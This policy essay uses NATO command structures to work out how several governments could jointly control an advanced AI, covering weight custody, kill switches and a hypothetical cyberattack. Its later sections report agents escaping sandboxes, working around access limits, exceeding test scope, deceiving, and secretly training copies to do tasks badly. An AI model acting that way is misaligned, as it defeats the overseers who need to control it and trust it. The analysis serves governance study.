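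Forethought's draft treaty contains no withdrawal clause. A member that left and trained a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission would no longer be in good standing and would lose all AI-related trade with the members. By contrast, Spain kept its army and its place in NATO after it withdrew its troops from Kosovo, though the withdrawal annoyed its allies.

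Investors in Bostrom's proposed company could leave by selling their shares, which would recover their money and end their influence. He is more concerned that the host government might seize the company. The United States could block the company's products or halt its research on safety grounds, but would promise not to nationalise it. To make this promise more credible, the company would put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the United States broke the promise.

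Bostrom also describes a kill switch that no country could use alone. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. He suggests that any two thirds of the countries should be able to stop the data centres. With nine countries, the data centres would need at least four messages to keep running, because six refusals would leave only three. Four countries could therefore not shut them down, though four could stop Forethought's project from decrypting its weights.

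The bridge powers would spread their project over a few main sites, so no single host would have to dominate it. Their greater weakness is dependence on the United States, whose government would have no vote in the project but could still delay it. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, and they assume that members could keep buying advanced chips from American companies.

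### Who gives the AI its daily tasks?

*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that other countries influence a small number of decisions, "letting the US call the shots day to day". Forethought expects this to make the project more acceptable to the US government and less bureaucratic.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the early Intelsat as a precedent for a joint AI project. Under the 1964 agreements, an international committee made policy, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellite system. The United States began with 60.1% of the committee's votes. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their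 votes the United States could then go ahead over European objections. This seldom happened, because the committee made most decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted American management only for a time. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979. Forethought likewise proposes temporary terms, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

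Intelsat shows that governments will let one country's company run a system they own jointly. But the satellite network mostly carried other people's calls and broadcasts, so its manager had few opportunities to use it against a member. Whoever directs an AGI could use it for almost anything, including against a member.

Suppose the members of Forethought's proposed project have approved and deployed a model, and thousands of copies are doing medical research. The American managers then move half of them to designing military drones. The alignment target is the same and nobody has released the weights, so those two safeguards do not apply. The allies could argue that the new work is a deployment decision, which would require the votes of six founders, but Forethought does not define "deployment" precisely enough to settle the matter. The members would be voting constantly if every new use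 counted as a deployment. If only the model's first release counted, the United States could assign any work that the alignment target allowed.

The other plans leave similar questions open. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the project while giving its appointed leaders "operational autonomy", but they do not say which orders that autonomy would exclude. They assume for illustration that the project will license its models, in which case each licence holder could choose its own tasks, much as members of the C-17 programme use their own flying hours. That would work for separate commercial jobs, but less well for a single large research effort that needed most of the project's computers.

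Bostrom comes closest to the military problem, arguing that regulations cannot direct a fast-moving AI project any more than they can direct a military campaign, which depends on field commanders using their judgement. His remedies include regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, and a permanent oversight board. These would help a government find out what the company was doing, but he does not specify which decisions a manager could take without approval. He also has mainly the host government in mind.

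*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for an institution of EU countries and close partners, divides supervision more finely. According to the Centre for Future Generations, which published the proposal, a board of member representatives would guard the institution's mission. Two expert boards, one for the mission and one for scaling and deployment, would offer guidance to help keep the work in line with the institution's goals and values, but member countries would keep ultimate control. An expert board that objected to a new use of the AI would therefore presumably have to persuade the member countries to stop it.

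The proposal that most directly limits operational authority is for a project run by one country. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development. She proposes a board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, that could approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of an AI system's permissions. The board would also set firm limits on the authority of AI systems that help with the project's research.

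Under Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, managers could assign work within the permissions the board had approved but would have to ask the board before widening them. If the drone designers needed access to classified weapons data, for example, the board would have to consent. Managers could still move copies between jobs that required the same access. Hastings-Woodhouse did not have to decide whose consent counts when several governments own the AI, and NATO's levels of command might help answer that question.

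## What would each level of command mean for a jointly built AI?

Suppose Estonia, Germany and Canada have jointly built an advanced AI and appointed a director to run it. They have told her to use it to protect their hospitals' computer systems until the end of June. In May she wants to move half the AI's chips to drug research, and Germany objects. NATO's levels of command could help the three governments agree beforehand on which decisions the director can make alone and which need their consent.

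NATO wrote its definitions for armed forces, so matching them to an AI requires interpretation. Only the tactical levels resemble rules that AI companies already use. The table gives a possible match for each level and the basis for it.

| NATO level | Equivalent power over a joint AI | Example | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Keep the weights, retrain the model, set the alignment target, shut the AI down permanently | Train the AI to accept work it now refuses | Inference, with some support from proposals for joint projects |
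| Operational command (OPCOM) | Assign missions and move computing capacity between them | Give half the chips to drug research | Inference from NATO's definition |
| Operational control (OPCON) | Assign tasks for a stated purpose, period and set of systems | Check Estonian hospitals before German ones | Inference from NATO's definition |
| Tactical command (TACOM) | Assign jobs within a mission already set | Search one hospital's servers for a virus | AI companies' rules for their customers |
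| Tactical control (TACON) | Direct the details of a job | Restart a server after the night shift | AI companies' rules, more loosely |
| Administrative control | Run the data centres and employ their staff | Hire guards | Inference |
| Logistics control | Set priorities for maintenance and supply | Decide which data centre closes first for repairs | Inference |

### What the owners would keep

Full command over an AI would include at least four powers: custody of the model weights, retraining, setting the alignment target and permanent shutdown. A director who held any of the first three could get around the owners' limits. With a usable copy of the weights, she could retrain the model elsewhere, and by retraining it she could teach it to accept work the owners had forbidden. Permanent shutdown belongs with the owners because nobody can reverse it once every copy of the weights is gone.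 The director could still pause the AI, as a general can halt a patrol.

Forethought's draft treaty makes a similar split, requiring a two-thirds vote for limits on the AI's constitution and the release of its weights. It does not mention NATO's levels of command or list retraining separately.

Retraining fits NATO's scheme least well. The 1954 resolution gave SACEUR direct control over the higher training of forces assigned to him, so training has never been purely national. But a brigade trained under SACEUR still answers to its own government, whereas retraining can change whose instructions an AI puts first. The owners could let the director make small, specified changes, such as training the model on hospital software, much as governments grant logistics control separately.

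They would also have to decide who may approve exceptions to the alignment target. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, but says it does not fully fit some models built for specialised uses. In a joint project, a director who could approve a specialised model under different rules could in effect choose a new target for it.

### What the director could do

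Operational command (OPCOM) would let the director move half the chips to drug research without asking Germany. A general reorganises his force by moving battalions, whereas the director can start another copy of the AI whenever she has chips for it. The owners would therefore do better to limit computing capacity than to count copies.

With OPCON for hospital protection, she would need their consent. The same distinction would settle the earlier dispute over Forethought's project, in which American managers moved half of the AI's copies from medical research to military drones. The managers could do this under OPCOM unless a caveat prevented it, but not under OPCON limited to medical research.

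NATO usually limits OPCON by function, time or location. Location is a poor limit for an AI, because a copy running in Tallinn can alter a computer in Toronto. According to NATO's 2020 manual on cyberspace operations, the area of an operation in cyberspace depends on which systems are connected, not on the usual geographical boundaries. The owners should therefore list the networks and accounts that the AI may use, because "Estonia's hospital networks until 30 June" is a much clearer limit than "work in Estonia".

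Under NATO's OPCON, a commander also may not employ a unit's components separately. Applied to the AI, this rule would prevent the director from taking a quarter of the hospital chips for another job. NATO's practical reason for the rule is weaker here, since a battalion that leaves its brigade may lose its field hospital, while a copy of an AI can often work alone. But the rule would also stop a director from gradually shifting an approved project's capacity to unapproved work.

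Below the director, hospital staff would give the AI specific jobs. AI companies already rank the instructions their models receive. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. Users and developers can change many of the defaults but can't override the hard rules. For example, the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, but it should not help a user build a bomb.

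Anthropic lets *operators*, the businesses that build products with Claude, widen or restrict what their users may do. An operator cannot give users more permission than it has, just as a NATO commander cannot delegate more authority than he received. A hospital in our example could let a technician restart servers but not use the AI on another company's network.

These schemes rank a company above its customers. They do not specify what to do when three governments of equal rank disagree. They also depend partly on the model's training, so a written order of authority does not prove that the AI will follow it.

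### Why hosting matters more than housekeeping

Administrative control over a brigade covers pay, personnel and similar matters. For an AI, the nearest equivalent is running the data centres, which means employing technicians, supplying electricity and guarding the buildings. Logistics control would let the director decide which site closes first for repairs, but not give one member's spare chips to another.

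Hosting a jointly built AI gives a government more power over it than paying a brigade's wages gives over the brigade. If all the data centres are in Germany, the German authorities can cut off the electricity, and German technicians may be able to copy the weights. A host that can copy and retrain the model has something close to full command, even if the agreement gives it only an administrative role.

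One remedy is to keep the weights in a few data centres with very strong security that another party can verify, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. The paper proposes this as a way to monitor how people use an AI, but the same inspections could reassure partners that a host had not copied the weights. According to the paper, security against the most capable states could take many years to develop. A project that began sooner would have to rely partly on trust in its hosts.

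### A force that no country sends

Full command, at the top of the table, is the hardest level to apply to a jointly built AI. Estonia has full command over an Estonian brigade before it transfers any authority to NATO, and keeps it afterwards. An AI that three countries train together has no *sending nation*, because no single government has ever held complete power over it and could lend part of that power. The founders have to create full command and decide who will hold it.

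NATO's manual confines full command to national services, so it provides no ready answer to who would hold full command of a jointly built AI. Forethought's draft treaty makes the joint organisation the owner of the AI models, but somebody must still act for the organisation when its members disagree about retraining a model. NATO's jointly owned radar aircraft are only a partial precedent, because their crews still belong to individual countries, while no running copy of the AI would belong to any one country.

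If the founders left the question open, the country with the computers would probably end up with most of the power. The host country's law would also apply. In Bostrom's plan, for example, the company would be subject to American law, and the American government could halt its work on safety grounds. The power to halt work is narrower than full command, since it does not by itself let officials retrain the AI, but it is far greater than any power the other countries would have.

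The founders could also divide full command over an AI among several holders. They could give custody of the weights to one body and the choice of alignment target to another, whereas a state acquires all its powers over an army together. They might let any member pause the AI but require several to approve retraining, because an unnecessary pause wastes time while bad retraining could change everything the AI does afterwards. Three designs show the main possibilities.

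### Each member lends its own copy

The founders could train one model and give each member a copy of the weights, so that each copy would have a sending nation. Estonia, for example, would have full command over its copy and could transfer OPCON over some of its running instances to the director, along with the chips they run on. The chips are essential because the director would already have identical weights.

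Belfield comes close to this design in one of his two options for sharing a finished model. In the first, users everywhere send their requests to a central model over the internet. In the second, the partnership transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which serves users there. Local copies could respond faster and run more efficiently. Belfield makes the transfer conditional on sufficiently secure computer systems, and he wants the original data centre to withstand espionage by states.

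This design keeps NATO's rules almost unchanged, but it gives thieves three places to steal the model from. It also lets each government retrain its copy in secret. After a few years the three copies might follow different alignment targets, and the partners could no longer assume that an assurance about one applied to the others.

Taking a copy back would be easy only if it had stayed on its owner's computers. A brigade leaves no duplicate behind when it goes home, but if Canada had sent the weights to a data centre in Germany, it could ask for their deletion and might never be sure that no copy remained.

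### A council holds full command

The second design keeps one model and gives full command to a council of the member governments. The council would transfer OPCON to the director for stated purposes. The council would combine the roles of the North Atlantic Council, which approves operations, and the governments that own the forces.

Encryption could support this arrangement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes *model locking*, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can still train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside authorised computers unless an oversight body issues a key. The system could also require several parties to authorise a release jointly. The paper proposes this to slow the spread of dangerous models, but a council could use the same method to prevent one member from leaving with the weights. Forethought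 would similarly require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

Each government would give up considerable control. Germany can withdraw a brigade from NATO even if every ally objects, but it could not withdraw its part of a single AI, because the AI would have no German part. If the council could outvote Germany, Germany would give up the power that NATO members have always kept. If every decision needed unanimity, one member could block a repair that the other two considered urgent.

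A key also controls only the release of the weights. Once the director has unlocked them for an approved mission, refusing to issue another key may not stop the copies already running, so the council would need a separate way to stop them.

### Members command only what they contribute

In the third design, nobody has full command over the model. Each government keeps command of the data centres, staff and money it provides, and can withhold them.

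Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute funds, computers, data or talent and receive access to the AI in proportion. They also cite work on *federated learning* by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol. In this method, computing centres in different countries help train one model while each keeps full control of its own data and equipment. But federated learning alone does not determine who holds the finished weights.

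*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method that would prevent any participant from holding the whole model. A large model processes its input through many layers. The project divides these layers into consecutive blocks and gives one to each machine, which runs its block and passes the result to the next machine. The blocks change over time without affecting how the model runs, so a thief who collected them at different times would not have a working model.

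The paper proposes this mainly for commercial reasons, since investors could lose their money if a participant walked away with the finished model. It also recommends keeping several copies of every block, so that the model survives if a participant drops out. The number of copies matters to governments that want a veto, because Germany can stop the whole AI by switching off its machines if it holds the only copy of a block, but not if Canada has another.

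Assigning blocks at random, as the paper proposes, could give members a veto by accident. Suppose the model has 30 blocks with two copies of each, spread at random over 60 machines, 20 from each of three countries. Germany would have a more than 99% chance of holding both copies of at least one block. If it then withdrew all its machines, the others could not run the AI without a backup. The project could avoid this by always placing the two copies in different countries. Any two members could then run the AI together, but none could run it alone.

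Somebody would still have to choose the alignment target and approve retraining. Dividing the weights stops any one member from seizing them, but it does not give the members a way to agree on what to do with them. The third design therefore needs a council too, though a member who lost a vote could at least withdraw its machines.

### What is a caveat on an AI?

A caveat on a brigade limits what that brigade may do. The owners of an AI could impose a caveat on it by writing the limit into the director's instructions, training the AI to refuse certain work, or denying it the passwords and network connections that the work would require. Denying access has the advantage of not relying on the AI or the director to obey a rule. An AI with no connection to a power station's controls cannot shut it down unless it finds another way in.

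Governments could hide caveats on an AI, as some hid them in Afghanistan. If each member had its own copy, Germany could secretly train its copy to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. The director could look for such limits beforehand by testing the copy on hundreds of practice tasks, which she could not do with a battalion. She would still miss a refusal that appeared only in circumstances she had not thought to test.

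If Germany forbids the AI to enter foreign networks and Canada forbids it to read patients' records, the director can obey both by doing less. But each new caveat removes another option, and she may end up able to do very little. Members' demands conflict in the strict sense only when one member requires what another forbids. For example, Estonia might have joined on condition that the AI defend its hospitals by every available means, including the action on foreign networks that Germany forbids.

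### A cyberattack at night

At two in the morning on 10 June, attackers begin shutting down computers in Estonian hospitals. Estonia asks the director to have the AI find and remove the malicious software from the hospitals' networks. It also asks for the AI to break into the attackers' server, which is in a country outside the project, and disable it. Germany has forbidden offensive action. The Canadian minister who approves new uses of the AI is on a flight, and nobody can reach her.

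NATO does not handle such attacks through transfer of authority. Its members instead use an arrangement called SCEPVA, for "sovereign cyber effects provided voluntarily by allies". Under NATO's 2020 manual, a commander who wants to affect a network that NATO neither runs nor has permission to enter must ask whether an ally will do it. The ally keeps all command and control over the forces involved. *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), published by C2COE, NATO's centre of expertise on command and control, confirms that allies decide case by case and calls the arrangement pragmatic.

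Each ally may also set its own limits, and the North Atlantic Council must first approve the operation, as the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* explains. Governments that lend NATO their brigades under OPCON have therefore chosen not to lend it their cyber weapons. Secrecy is one likely reason, since a weapon that relies on an unknown software flaw may stop working once others learn of the flaw. Members of a joint AI project might be just as reluctant to let a director use the AI for attacks.

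The manual also shows how to word Germany's caveat. It defines an offensive operation as one that projects power to achieve military objectives, so Estonia could argue that disabling the server is defensive because the only aim is to save the hospitals. But NATO sends any action outside its authorised networks through SCEPVA "irrespective of whether the intent is defensive or offensive". If Germany's caveat likewise banned all action on outside networks, the director would not have to judge Estonia's intentions.

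Germany has legal reasons for caution too. If a foreign state is behind the attack, Estonia may have the right to take *countermeasures*, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach of the law. NATO considers it unsettled whether other states may take them on the victim's behalf when the breach falls short of an armed attack. The same act might therefore be lawful for Estonia but not for Germany.

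**If each member has its own copy**, Estonia can immediately use its copy for both jobs, subject to its own law. The director can add the German and Canadian copies to the clean-up, because both governments have already given her OPCON to protect hospitals. The Canadian minister's absence does not cancel that authority. She cannot use either copy against the server.

Germany's caveat binds only the German copies, so it does not conflict with Estonia's decision to attack. But the German copies might find a weakness in the server while examining the malicious software. Under the 2008 German court ruling on radar aircraft crews, passing that to Estonia for its attack could count as involvement in an armed operation. The ruling was about people and might not apply to software, but Germany would be wise to state whether its copies may pass on such findings. Germany could withdraw its own copies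 at any time but could not stop Estonia's, even if the attack brought retaliation against all three countries.

**If a council holds full command**, the director can start the clean-up on her existing authority, but she needs the council's approval to disable the server because that is a new use. Estonia is in favour, Germany is against and Canada is absent, so the proposal fails whether the council requires unanimity or two votes out of three.

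A rule that counted silence as consent would change the result to two against one. It would also give outsiders a reason to cut a member's communications before provoking the project into a reckless response. If silence counted as a refusal of everything, an attacker could also stop the clean-up by isolating Canada. The safest rule is that the director keeps the authority she already has when a member is silent, and gains no more. Canada could reduce the problem by naming a deputy for the minister. NATO similarly advises commanders to plan a succession of command and an alternate headquarters.

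In this design, Germany's caveat either covers the whole AI or has no effect. If the council has accepted it as a condition, Germany's rule also binds Estonia and Canada, but if the council can override it, Germany has only a vote. Estonia's demand for defence by every available means conflicts with the German ban. The director could go ahead with the clean-up, which both countries allow, and refer the rest to the council, though Estonia would suffer from the delay. NATO officers likewise refer differences up the chain of command when they cannot settle them.

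**If members command only their contributions**, the director can run the clean-up on everyone's machines. Suppose the project has split the model into blocks and put a copy of each in two countries. Estonia cannot attack the server alone, because some blocks exist only in Germany and Canada. It could attack with Canada's machines, but Canada has approved them only for protecting hospitals, so the director should not use them for an attack.

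Germany would also find it hard to check whether the AI was obeying its caveat. Most German machines would receive intermediate numbers from one country and send other numbers to the next, and their operators might not be able to tell whether the AI was repairing a hospital computer or attacking a server. To do so, Germany would need records of the AI's tasks as well as control of the machines.

| Question | Own copies | Council | Contributions only |
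|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order the clean-up? | Estonia for its copy, the director for the others | The director | The director |
| Who may order the attack on the server? | Estonia, with its own copy | The council, which cannot agree | Estonia and Canada together, if Canada consents |
| What does Germany's caveat bind? | German copies | The whole AI, unless the council can override it | German machines and staff |
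| What happens if caveats conflict? | Each government's rules apply to its own copies | The director does what both allow and asks the council | The director avoids the objecting member's machines, if enough remain |
| Who can stop the work? | Each government, for its own copies | The director or the council | The director, or any two members who withdraw their machines |

The clean-up goes ahead in all three designs because the governments authorised it before the attack, for named networks and a fixed period. If the attack had come on 1 July, the director's authority would have expired. Estonia could still have used its own copy under the first design, but under the other two it would have had to reach its partners in the middle of the night.

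## Would the limits hold for an advanced AI?

The rules for the Estonian clean-up work only if the AI stays on the listed networks and each government can enforce its own refusals. With a brigade, governments can rely partly on the fact that soldiers cannot be in two places at once, take hours to move and belong to the country that sent them. An advanced AI has none of these restraints. It may also go beyond its task, and the country that houses its computers can stop it with a single order.

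### Withdrawal can leave a copy behind

When Spain took its troops out of Kosovo, NATO had fewer troops there. Suppose Germany leaves the joint AI project after supplying a third of the chips. If Estonia and Canada hold usable weights, they can run the same AI on the remaining chips. It will do less work each day but keep all its abilities, including any it learned from German data.

A departing member could also keep the weights and use them as it liked. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. That paper is about models anyone can download, but the project would have much the same trouble with a former member that had kept a copy. Even if no member left, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, a hostile state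 could steal the weights, or a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out of its developers' computers.

Chips are harder to replace than weights, so withdrawing data centres would still hurt the project. If the eight allies in Forethought's plan divided their half of the computing power equally, one ally's departure would remove 6.25% of the project's capacity, and four leaving together would remove a quarter. The United States could withdraw the other half and, if it had usable weights, continue alone.

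A small contingent's departure would not cripple NATO either. But a member with scarce skills can have a lot of influence, as Germany did in 2003, when NATO could not have kept its radar aircraft flying over Turkey without German crews. Expertise gives a member much less influence once an AI has finished training, so the member also needs some control over the weights.

### The decision to stop takes longer than the stop

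On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, got out of its *sandbox*, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline. The agent used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

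OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It described its safeguards the next month in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one of them, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. If, on 20 September, the system had worked as described and the person who acknowledged the alert had decided at once to intervene, the agent would have stopped less than 16 minutes after its first query, with nearly all of that time spent noticing the problem.

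The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided, and in a joint project that decision could take much longer. Ottawa sometimes took a day or more to answer its general in Kabul. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Messages travel faster now, but ministers still have to wake up, understand the problem and agree, and even an hour's discussion would last about a hundred times as long as OpenAI's halt.

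Governments could avoid most of the delay by agreeing beforehand on what triggers a pause and letting any member order one. They could require a joint decision to restart. OpenAI already uses an automatic trigger, which pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. But the September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so the owners would still need somebody on duty who could stop the AI by hand. They would also want to pause one task at a time, because halting the whole AI over a problem in drug research would leave Estonia's hospitals undefended.

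A joint project might find such a switch harder to build than OpenAI did, because Control Room covers only one company's research systems. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts doubt kill switches in general. Large models run in data centres around the world. Engineers design these to have no single point of failure, and a company may not control all of them. A halt also would not undo anything the AI had already done, such as deleting a hospital's records.

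### Who would refuse a bad order?

At Pristina, General Jackson could refuse SACEUR's order because the British government backed him and his troops would obey it. A government's veto is credible because its soldiers put its orders above those of a foreign general. A jointly built AI has no such loyalty to a government unless someone trains it in, and anyone who can retrain the AI can remove that loyalty.

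Soldiers also judge orders separately. James Blunt questioned the order to block the runways before Jackson supported him, and another officer might have noticed a different problem. Thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives some evidence of this from an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose how to use a shared resource. In two of the four models tested, Sol and Gemini, groups did significantly better when each agent received a different number in its instructions. The average number of tasks completed in Sol rose from 6 to 7.25, but fell to about 5.1 when all nine agents received the same number. Agents based on a third model, Haiku, all made the same choice in every condition. Sharing a resource is very different from refusing an unlawful order, but the results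 are a reason not to treat copies of one model as independent judges.

Training does have one advantage over an officer's loyalty. Colonel Housen took Belgian soldiers into the Panjshir Valley against his minister's wishes, and Belgium could not check what he was doing. If the owners trained a German caveat into every copy of the AI, it would apply at any hour without a German officer present, and the owners could examine records of what the AI had done. But Germany would need to be able to test the model and to prevent anyone from retraining it afterwards.

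People would also still run the data centres, and governments could rely on their loyalty. Hastings-Woodhouse wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to start an emergency pause. She also proposes a channel for dissent that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative to speak for staff who wish to stay anonymous. Germany could go further and require that some operators be German officials with authority to stop particular work. If the AI could not run without them, they would resemble the German crews on NATO's radar aircraft.

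### What if the AI exceeds its task?

Suppose the director tells the AI to remove malicious software from Estonian hospitals, and the AI breaks into the attackers' server because that is the quickest way to do it. The AI has ignored Germany's caveat without any human ordering it to. The owners might also dispute whose act it legally was.

AI companies reported several comparable problems in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it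 had found had minimal real-world impact.

A more serious case happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), testers asked the Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is more relevant to a joint project that wanted its AI to defend networks, because the project's owners might remove the same safeguards.

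Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is a problem for anyone who wants to copy operational control, which works by giving a force a narrow task, because limiting an AI's purpose does not by itself limit the methods it will use.

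OpenAI had related trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had shown more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI caught the problem before release. A joint project would need to be as willing to delay, even if one member urgently wanted the new model.

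Soldiers also exceed their orders, and armies have managed with training, supervision and punishment, which suggests that command can survive some disobedience. A NATO general can report a misbehaving soldier to the soldier's own country for discipline. The nearest equivalent for an AI is retraining, which the owners would keep for themselves. The director could pause the AI and report the fault, but might then have to wait for three governments to approve a correction.

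Denying the AI passwords and connections remains safer than telling it what to avoid. But two of the four behaviours Anthropic described involved getting around such barriers, so the owners would have to monitor the barriers as well as build them.

### What if the host government steps in?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, discusses the Commerce order as part of what he calls a de facto licensing system. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Yet an executive order issued earlier in June had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Four days before the withdrawal, Heath (2026) had warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the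 Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Forethought proposes that the project hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and names Anthropic as a possible choice. If the Commerce Department can make Anthropic withdraw its own models, it might also order the company to stop supplying a model to the project's other members. By October 2026 the administration had not published its framework for new models, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally could pay for years of training and then learn that the host's rules prevent it from receiving the weights.

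Governments could add other kill switches after the partners had signed the treaty. Stan describes a bill in Congress that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down. California's governor told state officials in September 2026 to advance a kill switch for the most capable models. An American data centre in the project might have to comply with both, whatever the treaty allowed.

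Anthropic had no treaty to protect it, but the partners could write one that exempted the project from export controls. That would help, although under American law Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute. The allies could also retaliate. Forethought suggests they could threaten to close their markets to American AI products or bar their citizens from working on American projects. It proposes these threats as ways to persuade Washington to join, and they would be weaker once the host had a finished AI.

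The June order is evidence that a host can stop an AI. It is much weaker evidence that a host could take one over, since the government did not gain the power to retrain Anthropic's models or give them tasks. The order also lasted less than three weeks. Under NATO's arrangements, a country can close its bases and airspace to allied forces, but those forces can usually leave and operate from somewhere else. A joint AI could operate from elsewhere only if its partners had copies of its weights and enough chips outside the host country.

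### One shared AI or several national ones?

Separate national copies would let each government obey its own rules, but the copies might work together badly. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a civilian version of this choice in *Worse Together*, comparing a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In every scenario, users competed for something scarce, such as computing time or appointments, but useful compromises were possible.

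The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The agents in these teams could send one another messages.

| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of four or eight |
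| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of changes included in time, compared with the best plan | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a particular request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

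When teams shared a computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as the teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but between states even useful interference could cause a serious quarrel.

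Paliskara and colleagues improved the teams without merging them. In the clinic, they told every agent to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Separate agents with these instructions did better than a single agent without them. Programmers' agents did very well once they knew the release manager's order of priorities. Much of the drop in performance from separating the agents therefore came from missing rules, and governments could agree on some of those rules beforehand.

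Agreeing would be harder for governments than for the researchers, who wrote one set of instructions for everybody. The experiments also measured what was best for the group, and the single agent belonged to none of its members. Estonia might reasonably accept a less efficient defence of its hospitals to keep an AI that Germany could not outvote. Better communication would not have helped in the dispute over the attackers' server, because one government wanted what another had forbidden. The results are a good argument for common procedures among national copies, but a weak one for giving up national control.

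*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose agents all worked towards the same goals. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if the program sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

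In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A government that tested one copy of an AI would therefore not know how safely a team of copies would behave.

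The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, so they were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the program.

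This study has limited relevance to the choice between shared and national AIs, because a shared AI would also run as many copies with separate jobs and could have the same problem. National limits might make it worse, however, because a German copy that noticed a fault in the Estonian part of the work could have orders not to touch it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their experiments had no rival owners. A software team could appoint a safety lead with power over everyone's work much more easily than three governments could.

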